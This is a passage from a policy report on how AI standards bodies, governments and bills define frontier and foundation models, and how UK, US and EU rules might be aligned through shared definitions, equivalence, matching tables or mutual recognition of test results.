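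An amendment adding generative AI to ISO/IEC 22989 is expected to take almost three years. DIN's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), a project page from the German standards body, dates the start of the work to 4 May 2024. BSI's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), the British draft for comment, came out on 25 August 2025, the day international voting opened. Voting closed on 17 November. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), a catalogue entry for the draft, forecasts publication on 17 March 2027.

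The 12-page document has a timeline of nearly three years. If the trend in AISI's cyber tests continued over that time, the length of the tasks that leading models can reliably complete would grow more than a hundredfold. Such a delay would make a capability threshold useless, though it does little harm to a definition of "token" or "prompt".

In October 2024 the committee supported a nine-month extension for a taxonomy of AI methods and capabilities, which moved its planned publication to 30 April 2027. Britain objected (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024). The taxonomy could eventually help with frontier models by giving evaluators in different countries common names for the abilities they test.

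European standards bodies often adopt ISO/IEC texts, and Britain still takes part despite leaving the EU. BSI, its national standards body, belongs to CEN and CENELEC, the two European organisations that adopted ISO/IEC 22989 unchanged in June 2023. Their members had until the end of that year to make it a national standard and withdraw any conflicting one. A British company may therefore use the international vocabulary in a BSI edition.

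### What the technical standards define

The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 22989 came out a year before policymakers took up the term "frontier AI". It distinguishes general AI, which handles a broad range of tasks, from narrow AI. The draft amendment to the standard defines more terms, including generative AI system, large language model and foundation model, but does not define frontier model or general-purpose model.

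The ISO/IEC draft defines a foundation model as one that people can use for, or readily adapt to, many tasks. This is ISO/IEC's closest match to the category that British and American texts start from, but the details differ.

| Text | Term | Breadth | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC draft amendment, 2025 | Foundation model | A wide range of tasks "in one or more domains" | Large amounts are typical but not required |
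| California, New York and FRONTIER Act | Foundation model | General output and a wide range of tasks | Must be broad |
| UK government, 2023 | General-purpose model | A wide variety of tasks | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | General-purpose AI model | "Significant generality" and a wide range of distinct tasks | Large amounts are typical but not required |

The phrase "one or more domains" matters most for biology. A hypothetical model trained only on genetic sequences might design proteins, predict their shapes and estimate their toxicity. It could well be a foundation model under the ISO/IEC draft, because it does many tasks in one field. It probably would not be one under California's law, which requires broad training data and general output. If California's legislature adopted the international definition, the law could cover specialised biological models that it now leaves out,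 provided they passed the existing compute threshold.

ISO/IEC registered a second amendment to the vocabulary in October 2025, so further changes are possible. A separate proposal (ISO/IEC, 2025) would create a standard for evaluating large language models, with a deadline of 9 December 2025 for voting on whether to start work. The standard would cover "open, general-purpose LLMs" but not proprietary ones, so it would exclude most of the leading models that AISI and CAISI have tested.

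Two of the committee's best-known standards deal with organisations rather than models. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, responsibilities and checks an organisation uses to control its AI work. An independent auditor can certify that an organisation meets these requirements. ISO/IEC 23894, published earlier that year, gives guidance on managing AI risks and adapts ISO's general method to AI. Both apply to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, so a recruitment firm that sorts applications with a simple program can follow the same standards as Anthropic, which obtained a 42001 certificate in January 2025.

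Under ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk. The auditor checks that the organisation has criteria and applies them, but does not decide whether they are strict enough. The Commons business committee complained about much the same arrangement among British frontier developers. A certificate can show that a company is well organised without showing that its latest model is safe to release.

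ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025) describes testing techniques and explains where they fit in a system's life cycle. In April 2026 the committee met in Singapore to consider ISO/IEC 42119-8, a proposed standard for testing generative AI. According to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026), the standard is meant to make results easier to reproduce and to compare between countries. More than 250 people attended the meeting, including experts from the United States, Britain and China. Such a standard could specify how two laboratories should run and report the same test without setting the score at which a model counts as dangerous.

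The European committee on AI, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, works closely with SC 42, but its main task is to write standards requested by the European Commission, which companies can use to comply with the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment. The Act itself, rather than a standard, defines general-purpose models. It also defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, much as the British government does. Developers of general-purpose models can rely on the Code of Practice until there is a suitable European standard.

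### From a British code to a European standard

ETSI, a European standards organisation that began in telecommunications, moved faster on AI security. The British government published a voluntary code of practice on the subject in January 2025. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification by April and into a full European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), that December. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the standard to the British code and to guidelines that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the American agency CISA published about two years before the standard.

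The standard sets out 13 principles, from staff training to the safe disposal of old models. It takes its definition of an AI system from ISO/IEC 22989. Its list of terms does not include frontier, foundation or general-purpose models. It doesn't need these terms because it covers all AI models and systems, except in academic research on systems that nobody will deploy.

The ETSI standard defines a developer as anyone who creates or adapts a model, which includes a start-up that fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model. The same start-up probably has no duties under California's law. ETSI's wider definition is practical because many of the standard's requirements are sensible for a company of any size, such as keeping a list of its AI assets and treating a major update as a new model for security testing.

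Because ETSI's standard covers all AI models, some of its requirements are too general for frontier models. For example, it requires "proportionate protections" where model weights could be confidential. A small company might reasonably protect a customer-service model with ordinary access controls, but the weights of a model that can find unknown flaws in well-tested software may need protection against foreign intelligence services. The standard doesn't specify when a developer needs the stronger protection. A regulator could set that threshold and still use the standard for models below it.

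### Guidance from governments and companies

Governments and companies have also written guidance outside the formal standards process. NIST first addressed the most capable models directly in July 2024, in draft guidelines on the misuse of "dual-use foundation models", a term from President Biden's executive order. The guidelines covered the whole life of a model, including estimating its abilities before training, protecting its weights and watching for misuse after release. NIST issued a second draft in January 2025, days before President Trump revoked the order.

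The testing centre's more recent guidance, a 2026 draft called NIST AI 800-2, covers automated benchmark evaluations of language models in general. Evaluators can use it on small or leading models, so NIST did not have to define the frontier again. Other countries can also build on it without accepting an American view of which models are dangerous.

The G7, which includes Britain and the United States, agreed a code of conduct in October 2023 for organisations developing "advanced AI systems". The code mentions the most advanced foundation models and generative systems but sets no threshold for them. The OECD describes the voluntary reporting framework that followed as a way to make companies' risk measures more transparent and easier to compare. Early participants ranged from OpenAI to the Canadian telecoms company TELUS, so taking part is poor evidence that an organisation has a frontier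 model.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, limited membership to developers of frontier models. It defined these as large-scale models that exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing models and can do a wide variety of tasks. British officials used a similar comparison three months later but included models that only match the most advanced ones. Read literally, the forum's definition would exclude a company whose new model only matched existing leaders. This probably mattered little, because the forum could interpret its own membership rules generously.

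### The international network of institutes

AISI and its American counterpart also belong to a network of government testing bodies. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), ten members launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 to advance AI safety and help governments understand the risks of advanced AI. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that the members had renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and that Britain had become its coordinator.

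Members have discussed methods and tested models together. In one exercise, they examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names Singapore, Japan and Britain as leaders and six other members as participants. The United States is the only member missing from its account.

In February 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science published eight points of agreement on evaluations. The list in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* includes stating an evaluation's purpose in advance, reporting uncertainty and describing methods well enough for others to repeat them. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced the agreement in the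 United States. Members had not settled how much detail to share about dangerous capabilities, or how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it.

British ministers had promised fuller guidance for July 2026, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished it on time. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the guidance was completed at the same time as a meeting in Seoul. The guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), builds on NIST AI 800-2 and is for independent evaluators who use existing tests that a computer can mark.

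An evaluator who follows the guidance first decides why the evaluation is necessary and exactly what it should measure. "Ability to answer graduate-level science questions" is precise enough, but "intelligence" is too vague. The evaluator then chooses a test that measures this ability and is neither too easy nor too hard. To keep results comparable, markers should always score answers the same way, but the instructions and settings may differ between models when the aim is to find the most each can do.

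Evaluators who refine a test over several rounds should also record each change and its effect on the results. Such a record might have explained why the same models scored differently on AISI's hacking tests in the two joint UK-US evaluations of 2024.

The network uses "frontier" only in passing, for models with "cutting-edge capabilities". The word appears in advice about saturated tests, which the leading models all pass so easily that the scores no longer distinguish them. The guidance defines dozens of other terms, but not "frontier". Usage varies even for the terms it defines. The network uses "capability elicitation" for what NIST's draft calls "performance optimisation", and it warns that other people use "evaluation" for a whole testing exercise rather than a single set of tasks.

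The guidance agreed by the network's ten members leaves out most of the tests that matter for judging whether a model is dangerous. It doesn't cover tests of agents, attempts to get round safeguards, or trials that measure how much a model helps people, so it excludes AISI's 32-step cyber range, the 2024 jailbreak tests and the biology trial with 153 novices. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results. These omissions are understandable in a first document. The network notes that many of the practices apply to agents too, and UK AISI says agents will get particular attention next.

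### Whether to agree on tests or definitions first

One view is that standards bodies should define tests and processes and leave thresholds to governments. Drunk-driving limits in the United States work this way. Utah sets its limit at 0.05% blood alcohol, while most other states set it at 0.08%. The states disagree about acceptable risk but measure the same quantity, so one laboratory can serve all of them.

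Having standards bodies define test methods and governments set risk thresholds suits what each side knows. Engineers can judge whether ten runs of a test are enough, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk the public should accept. Governments can also change their thresholds without waiting three years for a new standard. Most existing texts already follow this approach, intentionally or not.

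But the choice of test method affects which models pass. With only a few runs, for example, a model whose true performance is below the pass mark can easily reach it by luck, so a committee that chose the number of runs would in effect be deciding part of the threshold. Companies have most of the data and can pay staff to attend meetings for years, so they may have more influence over such details than governments expect. British and American officials would need to take part in the technical work, even if they kept the final decision.

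The OECD takes the opposing view, that a shared definition should come first. If Britain and the United States test different sets of models, a common test method produces little evidence that both can use. Developers also need to know which of their models a standard applies to. The OECD is right about the broad category, since Britain, the United States and the EU could probably agree on what makes a model general-purpose. Their descriptions are already close. Settling the question about specialised biological models would take some work.

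The case for agreeing on a definition first is much less convincing for frontier AI. The British definition depends on whether one model matches another, which nobody can judge consistently without common tests. A definition based on a hacking score has the same problem. If the two countries agreed on the wording first, each could still apply it differently, as the OECD's experience with a far simpler term suggests.

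Training compute may be the best place to start, because people can agree on how to count it without agreeing on where to set a threshold. Hazel, the invented model from the discussion of compute thresholds, is above the American threshold only if the compute used to generate its attempts during reinforcement learning counts. A standard could settle whether to include that compute, as well as compute used for synthetic data and distillation, even if the EU and the American states kept their different thresholds. It would not help with capable models trained with little compute, and it would benefit Britain only if Parliament chose to use compute as a measure.

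The network could draft such a method much faster than ISO and IEC, since it went from its San Diego meeting to finished guidance in about seven months. Once a version had worked in practice, national bodies could turn it into a formal standard, much as ETSI did with the British security code. A method for testing agents could follow the same route, but evaluators would first have to agree on how many runs to require, which tools to provide and whether to switch off the safeguards.

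## How differing definitions affect rules across borders

Companies release most leading models in many countries at once, so several definitions can apply to the same model. Some definitions are based on training compute and others on hacking ability. A developer can therefore have heavy duties for a fairly weak model while a more dangerous one goes unregulated.

### Two models under five sets of rules

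Models A and B are invented examples from different companies. Model A took 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, including all later training, and is very good at cyber-attacks. Model B took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and is poor at them. Each company had $2 billion in revenue last year and $4 billion over the past 36 months, during which it spent $6 billion on AI development. Neither company has trained a larger model. Both keep their models' weights private and sell access in the United States, Britain and the European Union.

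| Rules | Model A | Model B | Duties for a developer whose model is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| California law | Not covered | Covered | Publish and follow a risk framework; publish a report on each new model; send summaries of risks from internal use; report incidents within 15 days |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Not covered | Covered | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit and registration; report incidents within 72 hours |
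| Executive Order 14409 | Probably covered | Probably not covered | None; the developer may offer the government up to 30 days' access |
| EU AI Act | Covered | Covered | Notify the European Commission within two weeks; test the model; reduce systemic risks; protect the model; report serious incidents |
| British voluntary testing | AISI would probably ask for access | AISI might ask for access | None; the developer may refuse |

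The entries for the executive order are guesses, because the government's threshold is classified. Of the five, only the EU puts binding duties on Model A's developer. Model B's developer could try to persuade the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk, but showing that the model is weak at hacking wouldn't be enough, since it might still help someone make a biological weapon.

### What the mismatches cost

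Most seriously, governments could overlook Model A. If its developer kept it out of the EU and declined both voluntary schemes, the developer would not have to show any government test results before Americans and Britons started using it. Nobody has documented a catastrophe that began this way, but DeepSeek-V3 shows that a capable model can fall far below the American compute threshold.

Model B has the opposite problem. At the rental prices used earlier, its computing would have cost about $280 million, and if its developer spent another $5 million on audits and reports, that would add less than 2%. The larger waste may be of expert time, because evaluators can't work on Model A while they are confirming that Model B is bad at hacking.

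Different rules can also lead governments to repeat each other's tests. Suppose American officials, AISI and an outside evaluator hired to meet the EU's rules each need 16 days with Model A. The developer waits 48 days if they work one after another, or 16 if they work at the same time. Some repetition is useful, because a second team can catch the first team's mistakes. But if the teams use different tests, they can't combine their results. If each team ran the same test ten times, they could combine all 30 runs, which would cut the standard error from about 16 percentage points to 9 for a model that succeeds half the time.

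Incident reports may reach only one government. Suppose thieves copy the weights of Model A and Model B, and nobody is hurt. Under the EU's Code of Practice, both developers would have five days to report the theft to the Commission. The FRONTIER Act would require a report on Model B but not on Model A, California would require neither, and Britain has no such duty for AI developers. The British and American governments might learn about the theft of Model A from the news, although criminals could use the stolen model against British and American networks as easily as European ones. The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives lets state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports. A similar option for allied governments would take little effort, though officials would need to remove secrets from some reports.

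Developers can also choose where to release a model. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. That dispute was mainly about data protection, so it shows that companies will skip a market over regulation, but it doesn't show that they would skip one over a definition of frontier AI. Anthropic's decision to give Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations at first is a weaker example because the company never explained it.

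The FRONTIER Act would prevent one version of this because its definition of deployment includes foreign commerce. Model B's developer would have to publish its report even if it launched the model in Britain first. But if the Under Secretary raised the compute threshold above Model B's total, the developer could delay the release until the change took effect, at least 180 days after it was published. This seems unlikely to happen often, because the model would be six months older and the developer would avoid little more than some paperwork. Developers could more easily stop training just below a threshold, and De Mooy (2026) gives this as one reason not to treat compute as a definition of risk in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*.

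### Four ways to make the rules fit

Governments could adopt one definition, treat their different definitions as equivalent, publish a table that matches their terms, or accept each other's test results while keeping their own definitions.

| Approach | What the governments must agree on | Who must trust whom | How it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared definition | What to measure, how to count it, the threshold and how to change it | Each government trusts the other to keep applying the text in the same way | One country amends the text or its courts read it differently |
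| Equivalence | That each country's rules protect people well enough | Each regulator trusts the other's enforcement | One country weakens its rules, or they never covered the model in question |
| Matching table | What each term means and where the meanings differ | Companies trust the officials who wrote the table | The table goes out of date, or readers take a near match for an exact one |
| Mutual recognition of tests | How to run and report a test, and which testers qualify | Each regulator trusts the other's testers | Testers lose their access or independence, or the test becomes too easy |

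### A shared definition and the export-control lists

Britain could match California's threshold by putting 10²⁶ operations in a statute. Developers would have one number to check, but that threshold would exclude Model A in both countries. Under the FRONTIER Act, an American official could also raise the federal threshold by regulation, and Parliament would then have to amend British law to match. Parliament could avoid this by referring to the American threshold "as amended", but that would let a foreign official decide which companies British law covers.

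The Wassenaar Arrangement is the closest precedent for a shared list. Under this non-binding 1996 agreement, 42 countries, including Britain, the United States and Russia, agree on lists of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses. Members change the lists by consensus. Each country then puts them into its own law and decides which exports to license. The lists include technical measures such as computer performance, which shows that governments can agree on numerical limits for sensitive technology.

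The arrangement has a less encouraging record on hacking tools. In December 2013 its members added controls on "intrusion software", aimed at companies that sold spying tools to repressive governments. Security researchers objected that the wording also covered ordinary work, such as sending details of a software flaw to colleagues abroad. By then the EU had put the wording into law, including in Britain. The United States proposed its own version in 2015, dropped it after the objections and asked the other members to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members agreed to exempt disclosing flaws and responding to incidents. American rules based on the corrected text took effect only in 2022.

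A shared definition of a frontier model could go wrong in much the same way, and probably faster, because models change faster than spying tools. The comparison is imperfect, though, because export lists control what crosses a border, while frontier rules have to apply during training and internal use, before a model crosses one. A customer in London can also use a model that never leaves an American data centre. The lists generally exempt technology in the public domain, so they would be a poor way to control open-weight models after release.

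China is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which makes agreement easier but leaves out the country that produces many of the best open-weight models. Russia is a member and can block changes. Partly for this reason, several members have adopted matching export controls on quantum computers and advanced chip technology outside the arrangement since 2023. Britain and the United States could agree on a definition of frontier AI between themselves in the same way.

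### Equivalence and matching tables

Those newer chip and quantum controls are also a precedent for equivalence. When the United States introduced its version in September 2024, it waived the licence requirement for exports to countries with equivalent controls, and Britain qualified for many of the items. American officials decided this item by item, rather than for British export law as a whole.

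If the EU accepted compliance with California's law in place of its own duties, Model B's developer would save some work. But California's law doesn't cover Model A, so accepting equivalence for every model would free Model A's developer from the only binding rules it faces. The EU could prevent this by accepting equivalence only for models that California's law covers.

California's law already contains a narrow form of equivalence. State officials may designate a federal law or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are at least as strict as the state's, and a developer can then comply with the federal version instead. This works partly because the provision covers only one duty. Comparing whole laws would be harder, because someone would have to decide, for instance, whether a yearly audit in one country makes up for a slower incident report in the other.

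Equivalence can also end suddenly. In 2015 and again in 2020, the EU's highest court struck down an arrangement that treated American data protection as adequate, and thousands of companies had to find another legal basis for their data transfers. An agreement that relied on an American executive order would be even more fragile, because the next president could revoke the order on their first day in office.

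A matching table is a much less ambitious option. In 2023 NIST and Singapore published one that links NIST's guidance on AI risk to the Singaporean government's testing framework, so that a company using either can find the corresponding parts of the other. Britain and the United States could publish a table for frontier AI in a few months, since neither would have to change a law or accept the other's judgement.

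The table would be most useful where the same words have different meanings. "Large frontier developer", for example, appears in both California's law and the FRONTIER Act, but with different financial tests. A "covered frontier model" under Order 14409 need not be a "frontier model" under either text. A compliance officer could use the table to spot these differences, but it couldn't impose any duties on Model A's developer. A named office would also need to update the table, because an outdated official table could mislead people more than no table would.

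### Mutual recognition of test results

Britain and the United States already recognise each other's tests for some ordinary products. They signed a mutual recognition agreement in February 2019, and it took effect in January 2021, after Britain had left the EU's trade arrangements. For telecoms equipment and electromagnetic interference, an approved laboratory in Britain can test a device against American requirements, and American regulators accept the result, so the two countries don't need the same requirements. In medicines, regulators can rely on each other's factory inspections.

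A version for frontier models would let AISI test Model A by an agreed method and send the score to Washington. American officials and a British regulator would each compare it with their own country's threshold. They might reach different conclusions, but the developer would go through only one set of tests. Both countries would first have to agree on the test conditions. Guidance from the international network of testing institutes covers some of these conditions, but not for agents, which matter most for hacking.

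Product testing works because laboratories measure a finished device against published requirements. AISI can't test a model against a classified threshold, and even if it could, the model might change a few weeks later. A regulator can recall a router that an approved laboratory wrongly passed, but nobody can recall model weights that have been stolen or published. Many laboratories compete to test routers, whereas each government has only one or two bodies with the staff and security clearance to test a leading model for dangerous abilities.

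The incentives differ too. Both countries export electronics and medicines, so both gain from easier trade in them. But most leading AI developers are American, so Britain would gain early access to models, while the United States would mainly gain a second assessment of them. AISI's larger budget and published work on cyber ranges make its assessments useful, especially now that its American counterpart has stopped publishing.

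Regulators can take a long time to trust each other. The 2019 agreement grew out of one that the EU and the United States signed in 1998. Britain and the United States left out the earlier agreement's sections on electrical safety and medical devices, which had never worked properly. American regulators began relying on European medicine inspections only in November 2017, after assessing individual national inspectorates, and Britain's was among the first they accepted. Recognition between the AI institutes would be useless if it took 19 years, so they would have to start with one or two kinds of test.

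The FRONTIER Act could allow British testers to take part in American assessments without a treaty. The licensed organisations that would assess very large developers could subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, so a British laboratory might do the cyber tests. It would have to meet the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality as the organisation that hired it. The Under Secretary would write the detailed licensing rules, which could make this easy or practically impossible for foreign testers. The bill also requires large developers to explain how their frameworks incorporate "widely-accepted" international practices. A common UK-US test method could therefore influence American companies even without a reference to Britain in US law.

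Of the four approaches, mutual recognition best fits the way the two institutes already work, and a matching table would be an easy first step towards it. Neither would cover a model that no country has decided to test.

### Compute first, capability second

A two-stage rule would use training compute to select models for testing and then base the developer's duties on the results. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler proposed this kind of system in 2024. De Mooy wants any screen, whether it uses a published number or a classified test, to be combined with tests for dangerous abilities, checks for important changes after training, incident reports and a power to update the criteria. She would also consider how widely a developer releases the model and whether it publishes the weights.

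The result depends on the compute threshold. At 10²⁶ FLOP, officials would test Model B, find it weak at hacking and never test Model A. At 10²⁵ FLOP, they would test both. Model A's developer would then have to protect the weights carefully and perhaps restrict access at first, while Model B's developer would have few duties unless tests found biological or loss-of-control risks. The first stage therefore needs a fairly low threshold, which is practical only if most models receive a short test.

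Suppose 60 new models a year exceed the threshold. A short test takes two weeks of staff time and a full one takes 20. Testing every model fully would take 1,200 weeks. If officials gave all 60 the short test and only the six most worrying the full test, they would need 240 weeks.

The weakness of this system is that it misses a dangerous model if either stage misses it. If the compute threshold selects 90% of dangerous models and testing identifies 80% of those, the system finds 72% of them. Testing every model would find 80%, but nobody has enough staff to do that. Officials can find some of the dangerous models below the threshold if they have the power to call in a model after an incident or a tip-off.

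Some duties also can't wait for test results. A thief can steal a model before anyone has evaluated it, so developers should have to secure a model's weights as soon as they expect it to pass the compute threshold. Basic security, notification and incident reporting belong in the first stage, while decisions about access and release can depend on the tests.

The main advantage across borders is that countries could share the first stage and disagree about the second. If Britain used the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, both governments could learn of Model A from one notice, and each would then apply its own view of acceptable risk. De Mooy also proposes a fixed list of outcomes for American reviews: release, release with conditions, limited release, a short delay to gather more evidence, or a restriction under a named law. If allies used the same list, American officials could tell British officials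 what they had decided about Model A without revealing the classified evidence.

One bill in Congress would make government testing compulsory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the bill, the American AI Security Act, on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers of covered models would have to give the NSA access before release. Reviews would examine cyber threats and whether a model could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. They could last 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

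The Commerce Department would write the regulations for covered models. If it selected them by compute, the system would be close to the two-stage proposal, and at the current American threshold it would still miss Model A. AISI could also face a longer wait, because a full review would keep British testers out for up to 60 days if American officials continued to insist on testing first. To avoid this delay, the two governments would need an explicit agreement to test at the same time.

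### How federal preemption would change Britain's counterpart

A British official who wants a frontier AI law to fit with American rules currently has several counterparts, in the states and in the federal executive branch. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would make the federal government the main counterpart by stopping states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says this clause is aimed at state measures such as those of California, New York and Illinois. Britain would then deal mostly with the new Under Secretary of Commerce, who would receive incident reports and license verification organisations.

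This would simplify alignment between the two countries but make gaps in the federal law harder to fill. The bill's duties depend on its compute threshold, but its preemption clause refers to any "AI model" and to any company that trains or owns one. California therefore couldn't require Model A's developer to publish its policies on catastrophic risk, even though the bill itself wouldn't require this. If Britain copied the federal definition for consistency, neither country's rules would cover Model A.

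Under the "floor" version that Trahan proposed on 19 November, federal law would set a minimum, overriding weaker state laws but not those that protect people more. A state could then cover Model A by using a threshold of 10²⁵. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective", which Trahan's summary apparently doesn't specify.

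California's current law sets a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, which is weaker than the federal deadline of 72 hours. But its revenue test puts the heavier duties on some companies that the federal tiers treat lightly, such as a large retailer that has trained one model. A court could compare the laws clause by clause, which would leave developers with a mixture of state and federal duties. Or it could compare them as a whole, which would require it to judge which kinds of protection matter most.

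If federal law set a minimum that states could exceed, Britain could match it and still have looser rules than California, where many leading developers are based. Britain would probably need to work with both governments. The US Constitution prevents states from making treaties, but they can sign non-binding agreements, and Britain has signed trade memoranda with several of them since 2022, beginning with Indiana. A similar memorandum with California could cover the format of incident reports, but it could not give AISI access to a model that the federal government had decided to withhold.

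The bill would also make the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and the Secretary would have to publish any final order, with redactions where necessary. British officials would learn more than they did from the sudden directive on Anthropic's models in June 2026. But the US government could still cite a different reason for restricting a model, such as ordinary export control. Model A would not have this protection, because it isn't a frontier model under the bill.

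According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold margins of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, which makes the floor more likely than the July clause. The president can still veto a bill, and a White House order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court. Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, argues that a president can't abolish state laws by order. Britain would be unwise to design a statute around any of these outcomes before Congress or the courts have decided.

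### The case against aligning early

The strongest reason to wait is that nobody yet knows which definition works best, and a shared mistake is harder to correct than a national one. Parliament could change a bad threshold that Britain had chosen alone, but if the threshold were in a treaty, Britain would first have to persuade the other parties, some of which might benefit from the mistake. Correcting the Wassenaar wording on intrusion software took four years, even though experts had pointed out the problem early and in detail.

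Differing state rules can also give Congress examples to build on. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator whose frontier AI bill failed in 2026, made this argument at a Washington panel on 1 December, calling the states "laboratories of democracy" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). At the same event, Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade association, warned that states could define AI products differently. He thought inconsistent rules would cost small businesses most and might lead some services to leave a state.

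So far, state definitions have varied less than either argument implies, because legislators copied the same provisional federal number. Even Fiefia's bill used it, and according to Broadband Breakfast, the bill also put its heaviest duties on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, much as California's law does. The larger differences are between countries, and between the states and Order 14409.

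Governments will learn little about disasters even from that variety of rules, because disasters are rare. If serious incidents affected 5% of models under one rule and 10% under another, researchers would need about 435 models under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 20 new models a year under each rule, that would take nearly 22 years. The comparison would also be unreliable, because the same companies sell in most markets and may apply the strictest country's precautions everywhere.

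Governments could learn about more common events much sooner. Within a year or two, they could count how many models each definition covers, how often developers dispute their status, what compliance costs, and how many models with strong hacking scores fall below each compute threshold. The last figure would directly measure how common cases like Model A are. But officials can compare these numbers only if they record them in the same way, so the argument for different thresholds also supports using common tests and incident reports.

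Butler told the panel that Congress should identify the strongest state protections and match them in federal law. An international version of this approach would let countries keep their own thresholds for now and adopt a common one after comparing results. If governments agree on a threshold sooner, they could have the agreement expire after two years unless they renew it. A bad threshold would then remain beyond two years only if every party chose to keep it. Under the FRONTIER Act's two-year reviews, by contrast, the threshold stays the same unless an official decides to raise it.
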